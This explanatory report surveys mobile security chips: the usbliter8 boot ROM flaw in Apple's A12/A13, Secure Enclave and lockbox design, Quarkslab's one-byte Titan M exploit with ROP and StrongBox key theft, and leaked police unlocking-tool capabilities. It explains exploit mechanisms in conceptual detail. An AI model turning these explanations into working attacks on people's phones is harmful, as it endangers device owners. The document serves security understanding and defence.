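usbliter8 exploits a flaw in the USB controller, a circuit designed by the chip company Synopsys. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) explains that a computer begins each command to a USB device with a setup packet of exactly eight bytes. The controller writes each packet directly into memory and moves its writing position forward. It keeps up to three packets. When a fourth arrives, the controller moves the position back by 24 bytes, the length of three full packets, and starts again.

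The controller also accepts packets that are too short, which it stores in units of four bytes. It still moves back by 24:

three full packets: 3 × 8 − 24 = 0

three short packets: 3 × 4 − 24 = −12

Each round of short packets therefore leaves the writing position 12 bytes too low. After enough rounds, the controller overwrites data that the boot ROM needs.

Paradigm Shift found that the A11 is unaffected because its USB software resets the writing position after every packet. The A14 and later chips appear to be protected by a memory filter between the USB controller and the rest of the chip. Their boot ROM sets up the filter correctly, while the boot ROM of the A12 and A13 leaves it in bypass mode, which lets everything through.

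The A13 was harder to exploit than the A12. Its boot ROM signs the stored addresses that tell the processor where to continue after a function finishes, so an attacker can't simply replace one. Paradigm Shift needed several extra steps to get around this, but usbliter8 still takes control over USB within two seconds. An ordinary computer can't send the malformed packets the exploit uses, so the attacker also needs a small microcontroller board.

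As with checkm8, Apple can't repair the phones already sold. In 2019, Trail of Bits advised people at risk from checkm8 to buy a phone with an A12 or later chip and to use an alphanumeric passcode. The chip advice no longer holds for the iPhone XR, XS and 11, but an alphanumeric passcode is still a good precaution.

### What control of the main processor leaves out of reach

Paradigm Shift's original code let an attacker switch on a debugging interface and start altered software. In July 2026, Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* extended that code on the A12. With the new version, an attacker can read and write memory, run any function in the boot ROM, decrypt firmware with the application processor's GID key and turn off signature checks. Elcomsoft said it was adding the exploit to its forensic software.

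Breaking the main processor does not give an attacker access to the Secure Enclave, which has its own boot ROM and keys. On a phone that relies on TrustZone alone, an attacker who controls the boot ROM can usually control the secure world too, because the chain of startup checks that begins in the boot ROM covers both the main operating system and the secure world.

usbliter8 also has a drawback for an attacker who has seized a phone that is switched on. The exploit works in DFU mode, so the attacker has to restart the phone, which removes from memory the key that protects most app data after the first unlock. The iOS 14 check should then apply as well.

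According to Paradigm Shift, usbliter8 doesn't affect the enclave but makes it easier to attack. An attacker who controls the application processor from the start can send the enclave any input, even before sepOS is running. Blackbird depended on the same kind of access.

### What Apple changed from chip to chip

Apple has strengthened the enclave in almost every generation. Its security guide of January 2026 lists the changes, which can be matched with attacks that researchers have published:

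| First used in | Change | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A9 (2015) | Protection against power measurements | Recovering the UID key with a probe, as on the iPhone 4 |
| A10 (2016) | Seed bits that depend on the startup mode | Decrypting data after a DFU start |
| A10 (2016) | Keys that depend on the sepOS fingerprint | Loading an altered sepOS |
| A11 (2017) | Replay protection for memory | Restoring old memory blocks, as with blackbird |
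| A12 (2018) | Separate secure storage chip | Tampering with the enclave's stored data |
| A13 (2019) | Boot Monitor | Faking the sepOS fingerprint by exploiting SEPROM |
| Devices from autumn 2020 | Counter lockboxes | Removing the guess limit by taking over the enclave |

Apple added replay protection three years before Team Pangu presented blackbird, so it wasn't simply reacting to public attacks. But Mandt and colleagues had already criticised the enclave's memory protection in 2016.

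Replay protection gives each block of memory a number that changes whenever the enclave writes to the block. The authentication tag covers this number, so an old block doesn't match the current number. To stop an attacker from restoring the old number too, Apple arranges the numbers in a tree, in which each level protects the one below, and keeps the top in memory inside the enclave. To restore an old block, an attacker would have to change every level up to the top, which they can't access. This may be why blackbird isn't known to work on the A11.

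The Boot Monitor takes over from SEPROM the job of calculating the sepOS fingerprint. On the A13 and later chips, the enclave's processor can at first run only the code in SEPROM. When SEPROM has loaded sepOS, it has to ask the Boot Monitor to make the new code executable. The Boot Monitor resets the processor, calculates the fingerprint and only then lets sepOS run. It repeats this whenever the enclave loads more code during startup, and the final fingerprint goes into the keys:

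OS-bound key = f(UID key, fingerprint of everything loaded)

An attacker could therefore still use a SEPROM flaw to load an altered sepOS, but not to open the owner's data. Apple says this protection comes from hardware registers at a lower layer than the enclave. The protection doesn't help against a flaw in Apple's genuine sepOS, because that software has the correct fingerprint.

The A14 made the Secure Enclave less separate from the main processor. On the A11 to A13, the circuits that analyse the owner's face for Face ID are part of the enclave. From the A14 on, the enclave uses the main processor's Neural Engine for this work. A hardware controller clears the Neural Engine each time it switches between the two processors, and the shared data has its own memory encryption key. This sharing resembles TrustZone, and its security depends on the controller clearing everything.

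Apple has also begun moving some sensitive iOS functions into exclaves, isolated components that run on the main processor but are meant to stay protected even if an attacker takes over the iOS kernel.

### A separate chip that counts the guesses

With counter lockboxes, the separate storage chip enforces the guess limit instead of the enclave. The chip has its own processor code, secret key and tamper detection. Each lockbox holds a random salt, a value for checking the passcode, a counter and the maximum number of attempts.

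When the owner sets a passcode, the enclave combines it with the UID key and sends the result to the storage chip. The storage chip mixes this with its own secret key and the salt to produce two values. It keeps one as the check value and returns the other, which the enclave needs to decrypt the owner's data. Later attempts to unlock the phone work like this:

1. The enclave combines the entered passcode with the UID key and sends the result to the storage chip.
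2. The storage chip adds one to the counter.
3. If the counter is now above the maximum, the chip erases the lockbox, and the data becomes permanently unreadable.
4. Otherwise, the chip calculates the check value and compares it with the stored one.
5. If they match, the chip returns the secret value and sets the counter back to zero.

The storage chip counts each attempt before checking it, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting the power after a wrong guess. Replacing the enclave with another computer doesn't work either, because the storage chip communicates only with its paired enclave, over an encrypted connection.

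Even an attacker who fully controls the enclave should therefore get only ten guesses on an iPhone. But the storage chip becomes a new target, and its code is also permanent, so Apple couldn't fix a flaw in it with an update.

None of the iPhones affected by usbliter8 has counter lockboxes, which Apple introduced in devices first released in autumn 2020. Every iPhone with an A12 or A13 came out earlier and has the first version of the storage chip, which still protects stored secrets. An attacker who found a way into their enclave could presumably remove the guess limit, as on the iPhone 7. The A12 phones would be more exposed because they also lack the Boot Monitor.

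Some later iPads, including the eighth-generation iPad of September 2020, combine an A12 or A13 with the newer storage chip. Researchers could use them to test the lockboxes on a device whose main boot ROM can already be exploited, but they would still need a Secure Enclave exploit. For the A14 and later chips, there is no public exploit yet for either the main boot ROM or the Secure Enclave's.

### How much the missing exploits prove

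The evidence is strongest for the A11. Researchers have been able to control its application processor since September 2019, and in more than seven years none has published a way into its enclave. The A12 and A13 have had similar attention for less than six months. Blackbird became public ten months after checkm8, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of a similar attack on their enclaves.

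Private exploits are harder to rule out. Lovejoy reports that, according to a leaked list from Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, the company could unlock the iPhone 8 and X on any version of iOS. Lovejoy attributed this to checkm8 and a permanent flaw in the Secure Enclave, but blackbird, the known flaw of that kind, isn't known to affect the A11. If the list is accurate, Cellebrite probably had another method. The list also said Cellebrite could unlock the iPhone XR, XS and 11 up to iOS 13.7 but not on iOS 14 or 15, which suggests that Apple had fixed whatever flaw the tool used.

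Usbliter8 may itself have been a private exploit before it became public. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026) reports that the forensic company Magnet Forensics sued Paradigm Shift and a former engineer in a federal court in Georgia in July 2026. The complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), alleges that usbliter8 is essentially a secret Magnet capability that the engineer worked on between November 2023 and November 2024. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the exploit taken offline, but the order doesn't establish that the allegation is true. If the allegation is true, at least one company knew about the flaw more than a year and a half before the public did.

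Magnet says its capability gave police access to iPhone data they couldn't otherwise reach, according to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026). A boot ROM exploit for the application processor wouldn't be enough to open a locked phone with an unknown passcode. Magnet may have meant phones whose passcode the police already had, or combined the exploit with an unpublished way to bypass the Secure Enclave.

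## A one-byte flaw in Google's Titan M security chip

Titan M, the security chip in Google's Pixel 3, limited passcode guesses two years before Apple moved that function to a separate chip. In 2022, researchers at the security company Quarkslab took control of Titan M through a flaw that let them change a single byte of its memory. They could then copy keys from StrongBox, Android's most secure key store. Google fixed the flaw with an update, but Apple could not fix the flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot ROM that way.

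### What Titan M does

Quarkslab's *BlackHat 2022* (2022) says that Google used Titan M in the Pixel 3 through Pixel 5. The chip is 3.6 millimetres square and exchanges messages with the application processor over a simple serial connection, the SPI bus. The first extensive study of it was *2021: A Titan M Odyssey* (Rossi Bellom, Melotti and Teuwen, 2021). The three Quarkslab researchers found that its operating system is based on Embedded Controller, an open-source system that Google developed for small processors. It runs a fixed set of programs, called tasks, including these:

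| Task | Job |
|---|---|
| Keymaster | Creates and uses StrongBox keys |
| Weaver | Releases a secret in exchange for the right passcode and limits wrong guesses |
| AVB (Android Verified Boot) | Keeps the bootloader's lock settings and the version counters that prevent Android rollback |
| Nugget | Manages the chip, including its firmware updates |

Like Keymaster in TrustZone, Titan M encrypts each StrongBox key and passes it to Android as a key blob instead of storing it on the chip. The encryption depends on a random number that the chip generates and a value that the phone's bootloader sends when it sets up the chip.

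As with TrustZone, malware with root access should never obtain a copy of these keys, but it can use them because Titan M can't identify which app sent a request.

### Bringing back old firmware

Google had said it would publish Titan M's source code but hadn't done so by the time of the 2021 study. The researchers worked from the compiled firmware, which every Pixel 3 stores unencrypted. They identified many functions by matching the firmware's debugging messages to those in Embedded Controller. They also wrote a program, nosclient, that can send any message to the chip from a rooted phone.

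Some messages pass between the two chips only while the phone is starting, before nosclient can run. To capture these, the researchers removed Titan M from a Pixel 3, soldered a wire to each of its 64 contacts, and reconnected it to the phone. The phone still started, and they could then record the traffic, or disconnect the main processor and send commands to Titan M from a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

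This setup let them exploit a first flaw. One command printed a name from a list of five, but it accepted position numbers up to 255. Numbers past the end of the list made the chip print data from elsewhere in its memory, including parts of its boot ROM.

A second flaw let the researchers install old firmware. Titan M's startup check includes values stored in fuses, which should make it reject outdated versions, but Google had apparently never changed these values when it released new firmware. The chip also had a rescue mode that accepted firmware without the owner's password. The researchers used this mode to load a version from December 2020, then exploited a flaw in it that Google had since fixed. This was the first known case of outsiders running code on Titan M.

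The downgrade could not expose an owner's existing keys, because rescue mode erases all the secrets on the chip first. Google rated both flaws high severity and fixed them in October and November 2021.

### Finding the flaw in an emulator

The researchers also fuzzed the chip at about 75 messages per second. This found several flaws in the old firmware within seconds. In the newest version, it found two commands that crashed because of the same minor mistake, then nothing more in hours of testing. The researchers couldn't see what happened inside the chip, but they suspected that most messages were failing before they reached the deeper code.

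Melotti, Rossi Bellom and Teuwen therefore ran parts of the firmware in an emulator on a laptop. *Attacking Titan M with Only One Byte* explains that this let the fuzzer track which instructions each message reached and concentrate on messages that led to new code. The emulator couldn't reproduce functions that depended on the chip's hardware. Fuzzing this way missed one flaw the researchers already knew about, but it found a new one, CVE-2022-20233, in the Keymaster task.

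The flaw affected requests to import a key. Such a request contains a list of settings, each with a label and a number. When the label is "digest", the number selects a hash function, and Keymaster records the choice by writing a 1 at that position in a small table. The only valid numbers are 0, 2 and 4. Keymaster checked just the lowest byte of the number but used the whole number as the position:

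position checked = number mod 256

position written = number

One of the researchers' test messages used the number 40,706. Dividing it by 256 leaves a remainder of 2, so it passed the check, and Keymaster tried to write the value 1 to an address more than 40,000 bytes past the start of the table.

### Why one byte was enough

An attacker could write only the value 1 and, from any starting point, could reach only three of every 256 addresses. The Pwnie Awards site quotes the researchers as saying that "at first it looks like a very minor issue".

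But everything in Titan M's memory has a fixed address. The researchers could list every byte within reach and look for one worth changing. They chose part of a stored address that tells the chip where to put incoming Keymaster requests:

| | Where the chip puts the next request |
|---|---|
| Before | 0x192C8 |
| After one byte changes from 92 to 01 | 0x101C8 |

The chip then wrote the next request 37,120 bytes too low in memory, over data that other parts of the system were using. The attacker chooses the contents of that request, so a restricted one-byte write led to a large overwrite. By adjusting the request, the researchers replaced an address that determined which code the processor ran next.

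Loading data at random addresses would have made this much harder, but the chip's Cortex-M3 processor lacks the memory management hardware for it. Titan M had stack cookies, but their value was always the same, as in Apple's sepOS, and the one-byte write didn't overwrite them anyway.

Google's simple design gives Titan M's tasks all their memory in advance, which rules out the errors that programs make when they request and release memory as they run. But it also means an attacker knows where everything is in memory.

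The chip also blocks code from running in writable memory, so the researchers couldn't send it new instructions. Instead, they chained together short pieces of Google's own code, a technique called return-oriented programming, which the fixed addresses again made easier. The chain turned an ordinary command into one that copies any readable part of the chip's memory to Android.

### Reading a StrongBox key

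Stealing a key then took three steps:

1. The attacker copies the app's key blob from Android's storage.
2. The attacker asks Titan M to start an operation with that key. Keymaster decrypts the blob and puts the key in the chip's memory.
3. The attacker uses the exploit to read the key from there.

Melotti and colleagues tested this on an app they had written, which encrypted a short text with a StrongBox key. They extracted the key and decrypted the text away from the phone.

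The attacker must be able to send commands to the chip, either with root access to Android or by connecting to the SPI bus inside the phone. Connecting to the bus isn't enough to steal a StrongBox key, because the key blobs are in Android's encrypted storage. The attack also fails against keys that require the owner to authenticate before each use, because the phone encrypts their blobs a second time with a key that depends on the owner's password.

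The exploit could probably also reach the secrets that Weaver protects, since they are on the same chip. That would matter more to someone who has lost a phone, because an attacker with a Weaver secret could test passcodes without Titan M's guess limit.

### Google's response

According to the researchers' timeline, they reported the flaw on 2 March 2022. Google's Android security team reviewed the source code and replied two weeks later that it saw no out-of-bounds write. It asked for evidence from a debugger, which the researchers didn't have for this chip. They sent a working exploit on 20 March, and by the end of April Google had found the mistake.

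Google fixed the flaw in the Pixel update of 5 June 2022, along with four other Titan M flaws. It rated CVE-2022-20233 critical but at first paid only $10,000 for it. After the researchers showed they could steal a StrongBox key, Google raised the reward to $75,000.

The researchers had pointed out that Google advertised up to $1 million for running code on Titan M. But their 2021 paper describes that sum as a reward for a complete remote attack that gains lasting control of the chip. The 2022 exploit started from root access, so it didn't meet that standard.

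The mistake was in firmware that Google could replace, so any phone that installed the update was safe from it. Blackbird exploited a similarly small mistake, but in SEPROM, which Apple can't update. Titan M has a boot ROM too, and a flaw there would be just as permanent. The researchers managed to read this code but don't report a flaw in it.

The fix also depended on Google having repaired the downgrade flaw seven months earlier, because otherwise an attacker could have reinstalled the vulnerable firmware. Even then, Titan M would have erased its secrets before the downgrade, while the Nexus 6's fused key stayed the same after one. A normal Titan M update doesn't erase anything, but the chip won't start using the new firmware until it receives a value derived from the owner's password.

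### Titan M2 and Knox Vault

Google replaced Titan M with Titan M2 in the Pixel 6, released in 2021. The new chip has a faster processor, designed by Google, and more memory. 9to5Google reports that Google promoted it as resistant to electromagnetic analysis, voltage glitches and lasers. Titan M2 still communicates over an SPI bus, so Rossi Bellom and colleagues expected their research to apply to it as well.

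The best-documented attack on Titan M2 came from Google's own Android Red Team, which looks for flaws before outsiders find them. The team presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2022, in a talk about its work on the Pixel 6 before launch. Class Central's *Google Reimagined a Phone* describes the attack as the first end-to-end proof of concept on the chip. The slides by Xing, Rodionov and colleagues (2022) state that Google had fixed everything in the presentation.

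Outsiders have also studied the chip, according to Thinkst's *An Inside Look at Pixel Security* (2024), but none appears to have published a comparable exploit as of early December 2026. Anyone who sells phone-unlocking tools has good reason to keep such an exploit secret, so how police tools perform on Pixels may be better evidence of how well the chip works than the lack of published exploits.

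In *A Side Journey To Titan*, Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can clone a Google Titan Security Key. Despite the similar name, the key is a separate device for logging in to accounts, so the result doesn't apply to the chips in phones.

Google says the Titan M3 in the Pixel 11 brings post-quantum cryptography to secure boot, which should prevent someone with a future quantum computer from forging firmware signatures. Post-quantum cryptography wouldn't stop a memory error like the one in Titan M. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, predict that Titan M3 will make it significantly harder to extract data from a phone that hasn't been unlocked since it started.

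The attacks on Samsung phones described earlier reached TrustZone, not Knox Vault, so they are not evidence for or against Knox Vault's security. Samsung's list of detectors shows what the hardware is meant to detect, but not how well it performs against a skilled attacker.

### What a security certificate covers

Independent laboratories test some of these chips under Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. Titan M2 is certified under PP0084, a set of requirements also used for bank card and SIM card chips. Google says the process took more than three years. The laboratory, SGS Brightsight, tried to break into the hardware, and the certification also required audits of the chip's design and manufacturing. Titan M2 passed at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability testing.

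This is good evidence that the chip resists the kind of attack that worked on MediaTek's boot ROM. sec-certs' *Google H1D3 Secure Microcontroller with Crypto Library v1.5.2* (2025), a record of the current certificate, shows that the evaluation documents cover physical probing, side channels and malfunctions.

The certificate is much weaker evidence about the programs that run on the chip. According to the record's title, it covers the microcontroller, which Google calls H1D3, and a library of encryption functions. The title doesn't name StrongBox or Weaver, so the evaluation probably didn't include them. The one-byte flaw Quarkslab found was in the Keymaster task, the program behind StrongBox. A laboratory could therefore test a chip's hardware thoroughly and still miss such a flaw.

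The original Titan M has no PP0084 certificate on Google's public list, so the exploit doesn't show that a certified chip failed. The list also includes US government tests of Titan M2's encryption algorithms, which check that the chip implements them correctly. A chip can pass those tests and still mishandle a malicious request.

Certificates also apply to particular versions. Titan M2's first certificate, from July 2022, covered version 1.2.10 of the encryption library, while the current one covers version 1.5.2 and runs until June 2030. Google's list still showed Titan M3's evaluation as "Ongoing" in September 2026, a month after the company announced the phones that contain the chip.

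## What police unlocking tools could open

Companies that sell phone-unlocking tools to the police have more money than most researchers, and they profit from keeping their methods secret. They rarely say publicly which phones they can open, but leaks since 2024 have revealed what two of them, Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, which makes GrayKey, told customers about their tools. According to these documents, the tools could often copy data from a locked phone if its owner had unlocked it since it last started. Guessing the passcode was much harder, and Cellebrite did not offer it for recent iPhones and Pixels.

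### Before and after the first unlock

After a phone restarts, it is in a state investigators call before first unlock (BFU) until someone enters the passcode. The keys to most of the owner's files depend on the passcode, so they are not yet in memory. Entering the passcode puts the phone in the after first unlock (AFU) state, where it stays until it restarts or loses power. Locking the screen doesn't change this, because apps running in the background need many of the keys.

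App developers can choose stronger protection for their app's data, so that the phone removes its key from memory whenever the screen locks, but few do. In the forum thread *Cellebrite Premium July 2024 documentation*, the GrapheneOS developers write that even the messaging app Signal doesn't use this option on iPhones. They add that Cellebrite can sometimes get data protected this way anyway because of a bug.

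To read an AFU phone, an attacker has to take control of the operating system, which can already open the files. The Secure Enclave or Titan chip may have worked as its maker intended, since it released the keys after someone entered the right passcode. On a BFU phone, the attacker usually needs the passcode and so has to get past the guess limit. News reports describe both attacks as unlocking a phone, but only the BFU attack tests the security processor's main defence.

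A tool can also copy some data from a BFU phone without the passcode, such as the system files Android needs at startup. A claim that a tool can extract data from a BFU phone may therefore refer only to these files, not to messages or photos.

### Getting into a running phone

Many attacks on AFU phones use the charging port. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* (2026) explains that phones support many obscure USB accessories, and that the code for them probably contains exploitable bugs. Security researchers often give these bugs low priority because nobody can exploit them remotely. Amnesty International (2025) found that an attacker had used previously unknown flaws in Android's USB drivers to unlock a student protester's phone in Serbia.

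Apple tries to prevent such attacks with USB Restricted Mode, which limits what accessories can do when an iPhone is locked. Attackers bypassed it using a flaw, CVE-2025-24200. Android 16 has a similar feature, but only for people who turn on Advanced Protection.

Cellebrite may now have a way into phones that doesn't need a cable. *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on a leaked company document about a product called Advanced Unlocks. Cellebrite describes the product as a way into AFU phones, using a dedicated device with a stated range of about eight metres. One reader commented that Apple had already fixed the flaw. Another quoted the report as highlighting Apple's fix for a memory error in L2CAP, part of Bluetooth.

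### What the leaked lists offered

Cellebrite gives its customers tables, called support matrices, that show what its tools can do with each phone model and software version. Slashdot's *Leaked Docs Show What Phones Cellebrite Can and Can't Unlock* reports that an April 2024 table, which 404 Media obtained and verified, listed every locked iPhone able to run iOS 17.4 or later as "In Research". 9to5Mac's *Cellebrite can’t unlock many iPhones* (2024) says the tool supported the iPhone XR and 11 on iOS 17.1 to 17.3.1, with other models "coming soon".

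That table was soon out of date. By July, Cellebrite's documents showed that the company could get nearly all the data from even the latest iPhones in the AFU state, according to GrapheneOS's developers.

A GrayKey list leaked in November 2024 shows that a new version of iOS can limit what these tools retrieve. Schneier (2024), in *What Graykey Can and Can’t Unlock*, quotes 404 Media's finding that GrayKey could retrieve only "partial" data from modern iPhones with iOS 18 or 18.0.1. The list doesn't define "partial", but Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New leaks on police phone unlocking tech* suggests that it may mean information about files rather than their contents. For the iPhone 11, the list showed "full" extraction.

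*A deep dive into Cellebrite Android support as of February 2025* (2025), by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, concludes from a February 2025 Cellebrite table that the company considered almost every Android phone not made by Google or Samsung unlockable. In October 2025, someone joined a Cellebrite sales call uninvited and took a screenshot of a newer table for Pixels. *Leaker reveals which Pixels are vulnerable to Cellebrite phone hacking* reports that Cellebrite could extract data from the Pixel 6 to 9 in both the BFU and AFU states but could not guess their passcodes.

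| Date | Tool | Phones | Data without the passcode | Passcode guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Cellebrite | iPhones with iOS 17.4 or later | "In Research" | "In Research" |
| July 2024 | Cellebrite | iPhone XR, XS and 11 | Nearly all in AFU | Offered |
| July 2024 | Cellebrite | iPhone 12 and later | Nearly all in AFU | Not offered |
| November 2024 | GrayKey | iPhone 12 and later with iOS 18 or 18.0.1 | "Partial" | Unclear |
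| October 2025 | Cellebrite | Pixel 6 to 9 with Google's Android | Some in BFU, more in AFU | Not offered |
| October 2025 | Cellebrite | Pixel 9 with GrapheneOS, locked | None | Not offered |

These are sellers' claims, and a tool may not open a supported phone every time. But the companies wrote the documents for customers who would try the tools, so they had less reason to exaggerate than in an advertisement. In another forum thread, *Unsubstantiated claims about Cellebrite contradicted by Cellebrite*, GrapheneOS's developers say they see no sign that Cellebrite overstates or understates what it can do.

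Cellebrite could read AFU Pixels running Google's Android, but its access to Pixels running GrapheneOS appears to have ended with versions from late 2022. Android Authority's *Cellebrite leak highlights how much more secure Pixel phones are with GrapheneOS* (2025) gives slightly later cut-offs, in 2022 or 2023, for partial access to some older models. Both systems run on the same Pixels with the same Titan M2 chip, so the difference must come mainly from software.

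### Where passcode guessing stopped

Cellebrite's July 2024 documents listed no passcode guessing for the iPhone 12 and later or the Pixel 6 and later. The iPhone 12 was among the first iPhones with counter lockboxes, in which a separate storage chip counts the guesses, and the Pixel 6 was the first phone with Titan M2. GrapheneOS's developers think Cellebrite could probably still exploit the Secure Enclave in newer iPhones but could not get past the separate storage chip. Their explanation is an inference, since the documents give no reason, but it fits Apple's design well.

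The entry for the iPhone XR, XS and 11 is more worrying for Apple because these phones have the A12 and A13 chips, for which no public Secure Enclave exploit is known. Cellebrite could hardly have offered fast passcode guessing on them without a private way around the enclave's limit on guesses.

Cellebrite's in-house service was already offering passcode guessing in February 2021. *Anti Forensics Reverse Engineering A Leading Phone Forensic Tool* (Bergin, 2021) lists the phones it covered, which include every iPhone up to the 11, Samsung's Galaxy S10 and the Pixel 2, 3 and 4. The leaked list that Lovejoy described in 2022 included the iPhone 11 only up to iOS 13.7, so Cellebrite seems to have lost this ability for a while and then regained it.

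The Pixel 3 and 4 use the original Titan M, so Cellebrite was already selling passcode guessing on phones with this chip before Quarkslab published its first attack on it. The lack of a published exploit for a chip is poor evidence that nobody has one.

A gap in a seller's list can make a phone look more secure than it is. One forum reader noticed that Cellebrite offered passcode guessing for the Pixel 3 to 5 in 2024 but not for the older Pixel 2, and asked whether the Pixel 2's hardware was better. GrapheneOS's developers replied that the Pixel 2's chip was probably much easier to attack. They thought Cellebrite hadn't bothered to support it because so few people still used the phone. This explanation is less likely for the iPhone 12 and later, since police have many of those to open.

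Most cheaper Android phones have no separate security chip and rely on TrustZone alone. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026) calls this the most important factor in whether a switched-off phone can resist unlocking. An attacker who controls TrustZone on such a phone may be able to guess its passcode on other computers. The group's 2025 article says this makes any numeric code shorter than ten digits useless. A related overview, also called *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), warns that even a long password may fail on phones with MediaTek chips. That is true of passwords built from common words or phrases, but a long random password should still resist guessing.

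It is harder to tell whether these tools can open Samsung's newer phones. GrapheneOS's developers say that Cellebrite offered passcode guessing on every listed Android brand apart from newer Pixels, but each brand includes many models. On 2 December 2026, Passware announced that its software could decrypt the Galaxy S22 series, according to Forensic Focus' *Passware Kit Mobile 2027 v1 Decrypts Samsung Galaxy S22 and S23 FE* (2026). The S22 came out after Samsung introduced Knox Vault. If these phones use Knox Vault to protect the passcode, Passware's claim suggests that a commercial tool can now get around it. Passware sells the software, so its announcement is weaker evidence than a published attack.

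### Traces on seized phones

Phones that police have returned to their owners provide some independent evidence. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined four such phones, which the authorities in Jordan had seized from activists and other members of civil society between late 2023 and mid-2025. It concluded that the authorities had used Cellebrite's products on all four.

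One was an older iPhone with the checkm8 flaw. It contained a crash log from a process labeled "com.cellebrite.bruteforce", and the phone had apparently started from software loaded into memory rather than from its own copy of iOS. This is good evidence that someone tried to guess the passcode with Cellebrite's tool, but it doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded.

Another case involved a student's iPhone 15, a model with counter lockboxes. The student refused to reveal the six-digit passcode, so officers held the phone up to the student's face to unlock it with Face ID. When the student collected the phone after being released, a piece of tape on the back showed the correct passcode. The phone had restarted the day before the extraction, which put it in the BFU state. Citizen Lab couldn't determine how the authorities had unlocked it.

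The police may have already had the passcode, which is a simpler explanation than successful guessing against Apple's newest protection. They had the phone in an unlocked state before it restarted, and GrapheneOS's developers say that Cellebrite can sometimes recover the passcode from an AFU iPhone. Someone may also have seen the student type it earlier. The case shows that a BFU phone is not safe from an attacker who already has the passcode, but it doesn't show that anyone defeated the lockbox.

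### A timer in the Secure Enclave

Because AFU phones are much easier to read, police have good reason to keep a seized phone switched on and charged. Apple responded with inactivity reboot in iOS 18.1, released in October 2024. If nobody unlocks an iPhone for 72 hours, it restarts and returns to the BFU state.

Apple introduced the feature without announcing it. Police noticed that seized iPhones were restarting, and an advisory told investigators to keep phones with iOS 18 away from others. Techdirt's *Apple Snuck In Code That Automatically Reboots Idle IPhones And Cops Are* describes how Christopher Vance of Magnet Forensics then identified a timer in the code. Jiska Classen, a security researcher at Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, worked out how it operates. Lovejoy summarises the process:

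1. The Secure Enclave keeps track of when someone last unlocked the phone.
2. After three days, it notifies the iOS kernel.
3. The kernel shuts down SpringBoard, the program that runs the home screen, and restarts the phone.
4. If something prevents a normal restart, the kernel deliberately crashes, which also restarts the phone.

Classen began with clues in iOS and eventually had to study sepOS, which Apple still encrypts. The slides for Classen's 2025 conference talk, *iOS Inactivity Reboot*, show a few instructions from the end of that search. One instruction tests whether one number is greater than another, a comparison that a time limit requires.

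The Secure Enclave, a processor separate from the main one, decides when time is up, so malware in iOS can't extend the deadline just by changing a setting. But the kernel still carries out the restart, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel within the three days might be able to prevent it, although the deliberate crash should make this harder.

Three days is long enough for police to open a phone if they act quickly, but delays are common because investigators may be waiting for a court order or have many other phones to examine. In one of the Jordanian cases, the authorities used Cellebrite's tool a week after taking an activist's iPhone. With inactivity reboot, a phone left locked that week would have been in the BFU state by then.

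Classen expects the timer to stop many thieves. They can buy old police tools on eBay, but these may work only on AFU phones, and the timer could easily run out while a thief is still looking for a tool. Google added a similar, optional feature to Android in April 2025.

### Magnet's way around the timer

Magnet Forensics soon offered police a way to get around the timer. GrayKey Preserve and a similar mode in the ordinary GrayKey are supposed to keep an iPhone's data accessible while investigators wait for permission to search it. In a training video that leaked in October 2026, a Magnet employee says that "the AFU state is not lost" even if the phone restarts or loses power, according to TechSpot's *New GrayKey feature lets police stop seized iPhones from becoming harder to* (2026). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Police forensic tools may bypass key phone security feature* dates the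 video to early 2025, a few months after Apple introduced the timer.

The video doesn't explain the method. Classen told 404 Media that Magnet may have found a way to slow or stop the iPhone's clock, according to Slashdot's *Cops Can Bypass iPhone's Automatic Reboot To Get Into Locked Phones* (2026). That would explain how the tool prevents the automatic restart, and could also explain Magnet's claim that it stops iOS's scheduled deletion of old data, such as stored locations and recently deleted photos.

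Stopping the clock wouldn't by itself preserve the AFU state through a restart, because restarting removes the keys from memory. The tool would presumably have to save the keys, or something equivalent, beforehand. Magnet Forensics' *Preserving evidence in the age of inactivity timers* makes a more modest claim, that the phone "simply remains in its current state" and that the tool extracts nothing. The company's two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and there is no public test of either.

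If Classen's theory is correct, Magnet only had to interfere with the Secure Enclave's measurement of time, and didn't need to break its encryption or learn the passcode. Mandt and colleagues warned in 2016 that the enclave shared its clock generator with the main processor, but there is no evidence that GrayKey uses this connection.

### What exploit prices reveal

The prices companies offer for exploits are another rough measure of how difficult these attacks are. In October 2025, Apple raised its maximum reward to $500,000 for an attack that requires physical access to a locked iPhone. It offered up to $2 million for a remote attack that requires no action by the owner. Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, had advertised $5 million to $7 million for this kind of remote attack in 2024.

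These figures suggest that a complete attack on a current iPhone is difficult, but they don't measure how well the Secure Enclave protects the passcode. An attacker can read an AFU phone without defeating the guess limit, and a remote attack normally targets a phone already in that state. The figures are also advertised maximums, and the amounts paid may differ.

Exploit prices depend on demand as well as difficulty. A remote exploit is worth more because a buyer can use it secretly against people anywhere, while an exploit that requires physical access to the phone interests mainly police forces and border agencies. Rewards also depend on what the researcher demonstrates. Google paid far more for the one-byte flaw in Titan M after Quarkslab used it to steal a key.

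The cost to a police force is lower still, because a company like Cellebrite can sell the same exploit to many customers. The person who leaked the October 2025 table said Cellebrite's hardware cost about $1,000, plus a continuing licence fee. An ordinary police department may therefore be able to afford an exploit that took a specialist team months to develop.

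## What the phone record says about security modules on AI chips

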